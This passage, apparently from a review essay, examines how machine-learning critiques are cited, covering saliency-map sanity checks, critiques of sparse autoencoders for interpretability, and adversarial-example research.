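A saliency value is positive if the pixel counts towards the class and negative if it counts against it. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied to an early version of the critique in June 2018. They showed that the method fails if the scoring ignores these signs and passes if it keeps them. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledged this limitation in their paper.

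They concluded that methods that fail the tests are unsuitable for tasks such as debugging a model or finding outliers in the data. They hoped people would see the paper as a step towards stricter evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

### Nine to one, and why it misleads

An undated listing shows 2,324 citations for the paper by Adebayo and colleagues. Paper Digest's *Certificate of Recognition* (2026) ranks it tenth among the most influential papers of NeurIPS 2018, based on citations in research papers and patents. Grad-CAM is third in the same ranking for ICCV 2017.

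Hugging Face's *openalex scraper*, a table of OpenAlex records, has 22,060 citations for the conference version of Grad-CAM, and another listing has 20,561. These counts are 9.5 and 8.8 times the critique's 2,324. Both ratios are rough, and the true one could easily be seven or twelve. The listing for the critique doesn't include the source database for its count, and the Grad-CAM totals include citations from before the critique appeared in October 2018.

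The critique contains little that Grad-CAM users need to heed, and an author who uses Grad-CAM without citing it has left out a result in the method's favour. Grad-CAM has about nine times as many citations as the critique, so by the arithmetic of the first section, at most 11% of the papers citing Grad-CAM can cite the critique. That low share matters very little here, and it would be misleading to present it as eight or nine researchers ignoring the critique for each one who heeds it.

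Selvaraju and colleagues also introduced Guided Grad-CAM in the same paper, and that method failed the critique's tests. Some of the 22,060 citing papers presumably use it, which makes the critique highly relevant to them, but the citation count doesn't show how many do.

The meaningful citation gap is the one for guided backpropagation, but total citations measure it poorly, for a different reason. Springenberg and colleagues wrote mainly about network design. Their main finding was that an ordinary convolutional layer can replace max-pooling, a standard step that shrinks the image between layers. People cite the paper for that as well as for the saliency method, so dividing its total by the critique's 2,324 would overstate the attention that guided backpropagation still gets. A useful count would include only papers since October 2018 that use or recommend the saliency method, and it would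 have to reach 2,324 for the failed method to match its critique.

The large citation count belongs to Grad-CAM, which did not fail the critique's tests. Guided backpropagation did fail them, but there is no citation count for that method alone. This case therefore gives no good evidence that researchers neglected the critique.

### How far the test changed practice

Developers of new saliency methods adopted the critique's test. An early example is *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020), which is about methods that find important regions by hiding parts of the image. The paper reports that its maps became less similar as successive layers of the classifier were randomised, "passing the test". It also uses a second check, from Hooker and others, which deletes from the training images the pixels marked as most important and trains new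 classifiers on what is left. If the maps are right, the new classifiers should do much worse.

Later critics of the test also describe it as influential. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) says that the test is widely used and may have affected which explanation methods people accept or reject. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) complains that people often treat it as the only criterion. The 2020 paper suggests that these critics are broadly right, though critics have some reason to exaggerate the influence of what they criticise.

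Many of the critique's 2,324 citations are therefore probably method-use citations, from people who ran the test or needed to describe it. These people may not have stopped using guided backpropagation, so a high citation count is as ambiguous for a critique as for an original paper.

All of these examples come from people who build or evaluate saliency methods. Other researchers only use them, such as a hospital team that adds a few Grad-CAM images to a paper about its X-ray classifier. Grad-CAM passed the test in 2018 on networks trained on everyday photographs, digits and clothing, but Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that the same saliency method can do very differently on the test when the model and the task change. To rely on the 2018 result, the team would have to repeat the test on its own classifier. Citations to the critique wouldn't show whether it had, so a survey of practice in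 medical imaging would have to look for the test itself in each paper.

Passing the test is also weak evidence that a method works, because a map could depend on the network's weights in some way and still highlight the wrong part of the X-ray.

### The choice of task

Yona and Greenfeld agree that an explanation should depend on the model, but they object to the images used to test this. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a network with random weights may respond to the digit simply because nothing else is there. A trained network should respond to it too. The two maps are then similar and both correct, so comparing them does not test the saliency method. Yona and Greenfeld suspect something like this happens with ImageNet, where many photographs show a single object in the centre.

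In the language of causal inference, the task is a confounder. It determines what the trained network learns and also which images the researcher uses to compare the maps. The usual remedy is to make the comparison separately within each task and then average over tasks. If $E(x; M_t)$ is the map for image $x$ from a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network, the effect to measure is

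$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big[E(x; M_t) - E(x; M')\big]\cdot \Pr(t \mid x)$$

The 2018 test is the special case in which the sum includes only ordinary tasks. Yona and Greenfeld added artificial tasks, designed so that a trained network and a random one should rely on different parts of the input.

In the first, they deleted the bottom half of 50% of the MNIST digits and trained a network to detect whether anything was missing. For a complete digit, guided backpropagation now gave a clearly different map for this network than for a random one. In the second, they added rectangles or circles to the images and trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. Guided backpropagation highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

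The third task used pairs of ImageNet pictures, such as a cup of espresso beside a baboon, only one of which determined the label. After training, the network was about 77% accurate. In the example Yona and Greenfeld show, guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but it highlighted both pictures for a random network and for one trained only on ordinary ImageNet images. Plain gradients did as well as guided backpropagation on all these tasks, so Yona and Greenfeld saw no reason in the test to prefer plain gradients.

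These experiments refute the broad claim that guided backpropagation is insensitive to the model. But Yona and Greenfeld accept the narrower observation that on ordinary MNIST its maps hardly change when the weights are random. Someone debugging a network on ordinary photographs still can't tell from such a map whether the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld's evidence also consists of example maps that they judged by eye, which the critique warned against. This is more defensible than usual because they built the tasks and knew which object mattered.

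### Noise and unchanged layers

Binder and colleagues started from a conflict between the randomisation test and occlusion tests. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) do badly on the randomisation test. LRP passes the network's score back through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer. For their occlusion test, they used three networks and 1,000 ImageNet images. They used blurred patches to cover the 30 regions each map rated most important, then recorded how far the network's score fell. A good map should produce a large fall. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients.

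Their first explanation is that the randomisation test rewards noise. The test often uses a similarity score called SSIM, which multiplies two factors. One of them is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure how much each map varies, $\sigma_{AB}$ measures how far the two maps vary together, and $C$ is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, $\sigma_{AB}$ is zero. With variances of 0.05 and a constant of 0.001, the factor is 0.001/0.101, or about 0.01, close to the best possible result. A useless method that ignored the network and drew random dots each time would therefore pass with an excellent score.

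This weakens the case for plain gradients, which earlier work found to resemble noise in networks with ReLUs. They may have passed the tests partly because they are noisy. The concern is smaller for Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth.

Their second explanation is that randomising from the top changes the network less than people assume. A network can be treated as a feature extractor followed by a classifier. When only the classifier is random, anything the extractor doesn't respond to, such as a plain area of water, still can't affect the output, so a faithful map should leave that area dark before and after randomisation. Networks with skip connections, which copy numbers past a layer unchanged, change even less. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of one such network, its class scores remained strongly correlated with the old ones.

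They also considered a unit with random weights that receives two groups with the same number of activations, where every activation in the first group is at least ten times as large as any in the second. They proved that when the first group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the second group contributes more is at most about 3%. The regions that excited the lower layers most will therefore usually dominate the output, even when the upper layers are random, so a faithful method should produce maps with some similarity.

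The argument about noise seems to me logically the stronger of the two, because a method that fits no network can exploit it.

The argument about unchanged layers shows that some similarity is legitimate, but not how much, so it can't settle whether guided backpropagation's maps are too similar. The occlusion test is better evidence on that point, although Binder and colleagues concede that it has a flaw, since partly blurred images are unlike any the network was trained on.

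Binder and colleagues don't dispute the principle that changing the parameters should change the explanation. They object to using the similarity scores to rank methods, and would keep the test only as a yes-or-no check for whether randomisation has any effect. Five of the six helped to invent LRP, one of the methods that does badly on the test, so they had a stake in the outcome, but the theorem about noise holds regardless. They described the test as "often overestimated" in their 2022 preprint, and softened this to "can be overinterpreted" in the version published at the CVPR conference in 2023.

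### Attempts to repair the test

Hedström and colleagues tried to fix these problems while keeping the principle. Two of the four authors had also worked on the paper by Binder and colleagues.

Their first version of the test reduces noise by adding slight random disturbances to the image 50 times, making a map each time and averaging the maps before comparing them. It also randomises the network from the bottom up, so that no trained lower layers remain beneath random upper ones. As expected, gradient-based methods looked worse, while guided backpropagation hardly changed. The largest difference in similarity between any two methods shrank by about a tenth, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. If the averaging removed most of the noise, noise accounts for only a small part of the differences between methods.

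The second version doesn't compare maps with each other at all. It measures the complexity $\xi$ of a map by sorting its values into bins and calculating the entropy, which is high when the values are spread evenly over many bins. The score is the relative increase in complexity after randomising the whole network:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the original map and $\hat{e}$ is the map from the random network. If complexity rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the score is 0.25. The idea is that a random network has nothing orderly to explain, so a faithful map of it should be disorderly.

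Hedström and colleagues applied this to ten saliency methods on four combinations of network and dataset. No method came out best on all four, and none produced maps as disordered as a random map, even when the whole network was random. They concluded that all ten underperform in absolute terms. These results are less clear-cut than the division into passes and failures that most people remember from 2018.

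### Who notices the replies

Here the 2018 critique is the original paper, and later authors can overlook the replies to it just as they can overlook any critique. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* appeared at a NeurIPS workshop in 2021, and Hedström (2023) presented the first version of the repaired test at another, in *Sanity Checks Revisited*. Workshop papers usually attract less attention than papers at the main conference, where Adebayo and colleagues gave a spotlight presentation of their critique. The critique has also had about three more years to be cited than the first reply and five more than the second.

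Researchers who reply to the critique know of each other's work. Binder and colleagues discuss three earlier works that question the test, and Hedström and colleagues cite four. This is little evidence of whether others who cite the critique know of the replies.

A citation of the critique is uncritical if it relies on a contested part, for example by stating that guided backpropagation doesn't depend on the model or by ranking methods by their similarity scores. Citing it for the principle that explanations should depend on the model is acceptable, because none of the replies dispute that. Papers from before 2021, such as the 2020 study of masking methods, could not have cited Yona and Greenfeld or anyone after them.

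## Sparse autoencoders: a young method with many critics

Contrast-consistent search looks only for truth in a model's activations, but the developers of sparse autoencoders hoped to list all the concepts that a model represents. The first papers applying sparse autoencoders to language models appeared in 2023, and by early 2026 the method had at least four prominent critiques. This is the hardest of the three alignment cases to count because the original claims are spread over several publications and some of the most influential works on both sides are web posts.

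### How the method works

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a pattern of activity across many neurons. The patterns overlap, but this does little harm if only a few concepts are present at once.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. Its first half, the encoder, converts an activation $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, most of which are zero. Its second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from that list:

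$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j\, d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $z_j$ is how strongly the feature is active (the formula omits a constant term). Nobody specifies in advance what the features should be. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over many activations:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{m} |z_j|$$

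The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second favours lists with few and small entries, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Together, the first two rebuild it exactly with strengths 3 and 4, and the third does so alone with strength 5. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the losses are 0.7 and 0.5 respectively, so training favours the single feature. Many newer designs replace the second term of the loss with a fixed rule. A TopK autoencoder, for instance, keeps only the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero.

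Real autoencoders are far larger. One for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, might have 73,728 features for activations of 2,304 numbers, with about 160 features active at a time. To interpret a feature, researchers usually show a language model the passages that most activate the feature and ask for a short description. They can also steer the model they are studying by turning the feature up while it writes, then check whether the text changes as they would expect from the description.

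### What the original papers claimed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024, first posted in 2023), Huben, Cunningham and colleagues reported that their features were easier to interpret, according to automated scores, than directions found by other approaches. They also studied a task in which the model has to work out who receives something, as in "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". They located the features responsible for the model's answer more precisely than earlier methods could. They concluded that a scalable method that needs no labelled data can resolve superposition.

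Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published its own report in 2023, describing features in a small model that represented things such as DNA sequences and legal language. In a 2024 report, it extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with up to 34 million features. Some responded to the same idea in several languages and in images, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Turning up features related to deception or bias changed the model's output accordingly. Anthropic also acknowledged in the report that the list of features was incomplete and that it had no rigorous way to check whether the features captured what the model was computing.

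These publications claim that people can understand the features and that changing a feature has the expected effect. They also suggest, more tentatively, that the features are roughly the units the model computes with. Many researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would beat other tools at practical tasks. The publications don't claim this, but three of the four critiques test it.

### Steering

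*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with about a dozen other ways of steering a model or detecting a concept in text. The autoencoders came from Gemma Scope, a free collection that Google DeepMind had trained on its Gemma 2 models. The comparison used 500 concepts for each of two layers in two models, drawn from Neuronpedia, a website with automatically generated descriptions of the Gemma Scope features.

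In the steering test, the model had to follow ordinary instructions while working the concept into its answer. Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, adherence to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a low rating reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2, and ratings of 2, 2 and 0 give 0. The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a passage containing the concept above one that doesn't, so random guessing would score 0.5.

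| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of retraining | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, the new method in *AxBench* | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
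| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Counting words | not applicable | 0.914 |

The detection scores suggest that much of the problem lay in the descriptions. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick the feature that best matched a concept, the autoencoder's score rose from 0.695 to a respectable 0.917, although counting words scored 0.914. Selecting features this way did not improve steering. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the Neuronpedia descriptions are often shallow and partly explain the poor results. They were also promoting a rival method, which did well in the comparison.

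*AxBench* reports that sparse autoencoders perform poorly in use, and its title says that even simple baselines outperform them. That is fair for prompting and difference-in-means, but the autoencoder steered better than a linear probe trained on labelled examples. Anthropic had shown that autoencoder features can steer a model, and a lower score than prompting doesn't contradict that.

Jørgensen and Hansen replied in May 2026 with *Steering LLMs?*, which they call a partial rebuttal. They replaced the automatic descriptions with tags, such as "baseball", that people had given to their posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums. For each feature and tag, they measured how well the feature's activity predicted the tag. They dropped features with little influence on the model's output and tags with too few posts, then kept the 50 best remaining pairs. On several forums, these features steered about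 as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*. They still steered worse than prompting.

This is good evidence that *AxBench* underestimated the best features. It is weaker evidence that autoencoders match LoRA, because Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from *AxBench* rather than rerunning LoRA on their own concepts. Prompting also improved with the new tags, possibly because the tags were simpler, so LoRA might have improved too. Jørgensen and Hansen also picked the most promising features, whereas the *AxBench* concepts were a sample.

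The reply also seems to misdescribe the paper it answers. Jørgensen and Hansen say that Wu and colleagues used one steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues write that they chose the strength separately for each concept.

### Detecting concepts people already have

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reasoned that there is no list of a model's true concepts to compare features with, so a good test is whether the features help with a real task. They chose probing and used 113 datasets, with tasks ranging from predicting whether a headline had made the front page to judging whether one sentence follows logically from another. An ordinary probe uses all the numbers in the activation, while a sparse autoencoder probe uses a few features, which might help it ignore irrelevant details when data are scarce or unreliable.

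A naive comparison could easily favour the autoencoders, because someone who trains probes on dozens of them and reports the one with the best test result will get some wins by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore used what they call the "quiver of arrows" test, which imitates a researcher choosing among several methods. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and only then measured it on test data. They did this once with ordinary methods alone and once with autoencoder probes added.

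With plenty of balanced data, the researcher would choose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance would fall slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then cut the training data to as few as two examples, and in a separate test made one answer much rarer than the other. Adding autoencoder probes gave no average improvement in either test. Mislabelled validation data can't guide the choice of probe, so for mislabelled data they compared one autoencoder probe with an ordinary one, and again found no advantage.

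The autoencoder probes also performed worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One probe was trained to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences and tested on sentences in another language. It used eight features, one of which responded to materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the feature for living rooms improved the result a little, so the feature descriptions were useful for finding the fault.

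In a blog post about the study, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team, which had wanted the autoencoders to succeed, describes being "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they found a strong conventional method for comparison. The post also calls the paper's results "substantially more negative" than those in an earlier post of theirs. Anyone who read only the earlier post would have too favourable an impression, and databases are unlikely to link that post to the paper.

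In March 2025, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported a similar failure on a safety task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect when a user wants help with something harmful. The prompts included jailbreaks, which are worded to get around a model's safety training, and harmless requests that look dangerous. The team kept some jailbreaks out of the training data to test whether the probes would work on unfamiliar ones.

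Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect even on the new jailbreaks. A probe on a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe on about 20 features did well on familiar types of prompt but distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

The team then trained an ordinary probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ instead of the activation $x$. This probe also did clearly worse on the new jailbreaks, so having only 20 features was not the whole problem. The autoencoder appears to discard information that the probe needs.

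As a result, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority. Smith and colleagues wrote that their own results alone would not have been enough to change course. They also relied on parallel work, including the papers by Wu and colleagues and Kantamneni and colleagues. They thought the field had probably invested too much in the method, but they did not consider it useless and intended to keep it as a tool.

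These are also reports of autoencoders failing in use. Smith and colleagues go further and write that current autoencoders are clearly far from capturing a definitive set of the model's concepts, if one exists. Their probing experiment can't establish this on its own, because the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept. In that case, an autoencoder could work as intended and still do badly in the experiment.

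The three critiques are not fully independent. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote both the DeepMind report and the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues. Both also helped build Gemma Scope, so it is hard to suspect them of hostility to the method. But all three studies used Gemma Scope for their main experiments, so a weakness peculiar to it would affect all three sets of results. The main safeguard is that Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core experiments on another company's model with different autoencoders.

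### Finding concepts nobody has asked about

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, a position paper from June 2025, accepts the negative results but argues that they concern the wrong kind of task. In steering and probing, the researcher starts with a concept, such as baseball or harmful intent, so a method that learns from labelled examples of it has an obvious advantage. An autoencoder is more promising when the researcher doesn't know what to look for. Researchers could use one to find unexpected details in patients' records that predict an illness, or to find what has biased a model's decisions.

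In the DeepMind report, for example, Smith and colleagues used an autoencoder to discover that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. A probe could have used this difference to tell the prompts apart without detecting harm. The team removed the difference before comparing the methods, and they point out that doing so helped the ordinary probes too.

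However, Kantamneni and colleagues also tried using autoencoders to find faults in datasets, and got similar results with simpler methods. The position paper's argument is therefore plausible, but it needs the same strong comparisons as the claims about steering and probing. It is also narrower than some claims made for autoencoders, and doesn't support citing the original papers as proof that they are the best way to control a model.

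### Partly random autoencoders

In February 2026, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues came closest to testing whether the features are the model's own units. Their paper, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether the usual scores distinguish a trained autoencoder from a partly random one, much as the 2018 saliency checks had compared trained networks with random ones.

They began with artificial data, where the right answer is known. They chose 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and generated activations by adding about 20 of them at a time. Then they trained autoencoders of four designs, each with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time. When some directions occurred much more often than others, as concepts do in real text, all four designs captured about 71% of the variation in the data. But the TopK design recovered only 43% of the true directions,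 and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, mostly the common ones. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three almost none.

So autoencoders of at least three popular designs can reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong features, contrary to the assumption that good reconstruction means the right features have been found. The TopK result shows that the method can succeed when conditions are easy.

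For real language models, Korznikov and colleagues built three handicapped versions:

- In the frozen decoder, the directions $d_j$ were random and never changed.
- In the frozen encoder, random numbers determined which inputs each feature responded to, and training could adjust only the threshold and the decoder.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction started at random and could move only a limited distance.

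Such baselines nearly matched fully trained autoencoders. They scored 0.87 against the autoencoders' 0.90 for interpretability, meaning how well a language model could use a feature's description to predict when the feature is active. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing, which means changing one fact in the model's output (such as the country Paris is in) without disturbing others.

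These figures appear to come from the soft-frozen version, which is the least random of the three. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. This permits a turn of about 37 degrees. Let $r$ be the random starting direction and $t$ a useful direction at right angles to it, both of length one. The permitted direction

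$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,t$$

has a similarity of 0.6 with $t$. In a space with 2,304 dimensions almost any two directions are nearly at right angles, so training can bring a soft-frozen feature fairly close to almost any target. The soft-frozen version may do well partly because it has learned a good deal.

The stricter versions did worse on most measures. The trained autoencoder captured 85% of the variation in real activations, the soft-frozen version 79%, the frozen encoder 60% and the frozen decoder 58%. In editing, the frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for full training. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's features had interpretability scores above 0.7. The exception was probing, where the frozen decoder matched the trained autoencoder's score of 0.70 at one setting. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of features, a few will match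 almost any concept by chance.

Small differences in these scores may also be noise. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) measured the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds. It found that, on the model and layer Korznikov and colleagues mainly used, two single measurements must differ by at least 0.016 for interpretability, 0.035 for probing with one feature and 0.004 for editing before the difference is reliable. If these thresholds carry over, the trained autoencoder's 0.03 lead in interpretability and the partly random version's tiny lead in editing would be reliable, but the trained autoencoder's 0.03 lead in probing may not be.

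Chanin's audit supports the complaint about the scores. Two other measures in the standard test suite got worse as the autoencoder trained, which would imply that an untrained one is better. The most reliable measure he found was based on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues. Korznikov and colleagues used an older probing test with only five datasets, so their baselines might not do as well on the newer test.

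Korznikov and colleagues write that their findings are "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". The findings undermine the evidence that autoencoders find a model's own concepts, but they don't show that the features are wrong. If a partly random autoencoder scores almost as well as a trained one, the score can't confirm the strongest reading of the original claims. So none of the four critiques is a refutation like the theorem about contrast-consistent search, though the experiment with artificial data comes close to refuting the claim that autoencoders resolve superposition.

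### A task where training clearly matters

Korznikov and colleagues say that beating their baselines by a wide margin would be better evidence of real features. Yang, Meng and colleagues report something similar in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (October 2026). They used autoencoders to match items that different systems write in different ways, such as a mathematical problem stated in two programming languages for proofs.

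The method describes each item by its active features and gives more weight to rare ones. If $N$ is the number of items and feature $j$ is active on $n_j$ of them, its weight is

$$w_j = \log \frac{N}{1 + n_j}$$

or zero if this is negative. With 1,000 items, a feature that is active on 999 gets a weight of zero, and a feature active on 9 gets about 4.6. The method then picks the candidate whose weighted features are most similar.

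Yang and colleagues compared the trained features with a random dictionary that had the same feature count, sparsity and weighting. The score is the average of 1 divided by the correct item's rank, so first place counts as 1 and second as 0.5. On matching Lean 4 statements to the same problems in HOL Light, the trained features scored 0.898 and the random ones 0.349. For Metamath, another proof language, the scores were 0.661 and 0.146. The trained features scored higher on every task, though sometimes only slightly.

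Without the weighting, they mostly did worse than the model's ordinary activations, because a few features that are active almost everywhere swamped the rest. One of these, described as "mathematical or programming notation", was active on 99% of the tokens in a large text collection.

This is the best evidence so far that training puts useful structure into the features. It does not fully answer Korznikov and colleagues, because an entirely random dictionary is a much weaker baseline than their soft-frozen version. An obvious next experiment would be to test the soft-frozen version on these matching tasks.

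### Web posts, late preprints and double names

The citation gap is harder to measure here than in the other two cases. Anthropic published both reports on its own website, in a series called the Transformer Circuits Thread. The 2024 report appeared on arXiv, the main preprint server for machine learning, only in May 2026, so until then citations to it usually pointed to a web page. Jørgensen and Hansen, for example, list both Anthropic reports with web addresses and no journal or preprint number.

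OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar can miss such citations if they have no record of the web page. Google Scholar is more likely to find the page but may create several entries for it. Old citations go to the web page, but new ones may go to the new preprint. The count could therefore jump after May 2026 only because a database had started to recognise the report.

The DeepMind report, which is one of the critiques, has the same problem. Smith and colleagues published it as a web post because they did not think the material suited a paper. Korznikov and colleagues cite it, but a database with no record of it would not count that citation. Kantamneni and colleagues, however, published at the ICML conference in 2025, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* is listed on the ICML 2026 website, so both critiques should be easy to find in databases.

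Even the original paper with a normal conference record is cited in two ways. Many papers cite it as Cunningham et al. (2023), but Korznikov and colleagues cite the 2024 conference version, which lists Huben first. Software that matches papers by title will probably merge the two, but a search by first author and year will treat them as separate papers.

The error can go in either direction. Suppose a database finds a share $s_O$ of the citations to the original and a share $s_C$ of those to the critique. The measured gap is then

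$$\frac{s_O\, O}{s_C\, C}$$

Suppose an original work has 500 citations and its critique has 100, a true ratio of 5. If the database finds only 40% of a web post's citations, the measured ratio is 2 (200 to 100) when the original is the web post and 12.5 (500 to 40) when the critique is. The citation total for either Anthropic report or the DeepMind post is therefore best read as a minimum, and a ratio that involves any of them could be off by a factor of two or more. To get a usable ratio, someone would have to collect the different records for each work and remove the duplicates by hand.

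When a method has several critiques, an author who wants to acknowledge the dispute may cite only one. Each critique can then have far fewer citations than the original claim, even if most papers that cite the claim also cite a critique. Adding up the critiques' citations doesn't solve this, because a paper that cites three would count three times. It is better to count the papers that cite at least one, starting from the date of the first critique.

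### Five papers from 2026

As examples, the table lists five papers from May to October 2026 that cite the original work and shows which of the four critiques each one discusses.

| Paper | Month | Critique | What the paper does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jørgensen and Hansen | May | Wu and colleagues | Argues against it |
| Chanin | May | Kantamneni and colleagues | Adopts its test and finds it reliable |
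| Huang and colleagues | September | Korznikov and colleagues | Uses it as a reason to look beyond reconstruction |
| Yang and colleagues | October | Kantamneni and colleagues | Offers a counterexample to its doubts |
| Ghosh and colleagues | October | None discussed | Raises a related doubt of its own |

At least four of the five papers cite at least one critique. At least two cite Kantamneni et al., at least one cites Wu et al., and at least one cites Korznikov et al. In this tiny sample, the citation gap could be as wide as 2.5 to 1 for Kantamneni et al. alone, but it is at most 1.25 to 1 for the critiques taken together.

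The two papers not yet described also show that authors can share a critic's worry without joining the dispute. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked whether a feature stays active when someone rephrases a sentence without changing its meaning. In the larger autoencoders, rare features stayed active only about 59% of the time. The paper calls a feature a candidate unit of analysis rather than a guaranteed concept, so it does not use the original claims uncritically.

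Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. Those trained on less data soon came close to its reconstruction scores, but only 2% of their features closely matched its features at 5 million tokens, and only 29% at 50 million. This is consistent with Korznikov and colleagues' view that good scores don't guarantee particular features. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge criticism of the method, discussing earlier doubts about whether repeated training yields the same features.

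The paper by Yang and colleagues comes closest to an uncritical citation, though calling it uncritical would be harsh. Its abstract states that every dimension of the autoencoder's output has a human-readable meaning, a claim that relies on automatic descriptions, which Korznikov and colleagues found to be weak evidence. But Yang and colleagues also mention doubts about the method and ran their own comparison with random features.

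Four out of five is probably far above the rate for the whole literature. Three of the papers evaluate autoencoders or try to repair them, and one replies to a critique, so their authors had good reason to know about the dispute. A proper sample would have to include many papers that mention sparse autoencoders only in passing, whose authors have much less reason to know about it.

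## Adversarial examples and emergent abilities: critiques that were noticed and one that was not

Critiques in machine learning sometimes become well known. The ones in this section concern whether image classifiers can resist deliberate manipulation and whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they grow. Two won awards at leading conferences, and one of them is among the most cited papers of its conference year. Another appeared in a small online journal and has about 2% as many citations as the paper it answers.

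### Bugs or features

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. Changes too faint for a person to notice can make a classifier label a photograph of a dog as a plane. Many researchers saw this as a defect that better training would eventually remove.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Image datasets contain what they called non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the label but that people can't see and small changes can reverse. A classifier trained for accuracy learns to use these patterns, and an attacker can then reverse them.

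"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" reports its main experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers altered each training image until a classifier mistook it for the next class on the list, then labelled it as that class, so pictures that anyone would recognise as cats were labelled "deer". They trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. With one type of attack, it was right 43.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Because the visible content of the training images pointed to the wrong answers, the classifier must have learned something useful from the invisible alterations.

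Three months later, Nakkiran (2019) replied in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He built adversarial examples from which a new classifier could not learn in this way. An attacker normally alters an image $x$ to reduce the loss $L(f, x, t)$, which is low when the classifier $f$ assigns the image to the wrong class $t$. Nakkiran added a term for ten other classifiers $f_1, \dots, f_{10}$, trained separately on the same task, and the correct class $y$:

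$$L(f, x, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y)$$

This sum is low only if $f$ makes the mistake while the other ten still classify the image correctly. A real pattern for "deer" would probably affect all eleven classifiers, so a change that misleads only one is more likely to exploit a quirk of that classifier.

| | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Misleads the classifier under attack | 99.6% | 98.6% |
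| Also misleads a newly trained classifier | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After training on the altered images: gives the correct label | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After training on the altered images: gives the shifted label | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The classifier trained on Nakkiran's images mostly learned what a person would expect from such labels, which is to call cats deer.

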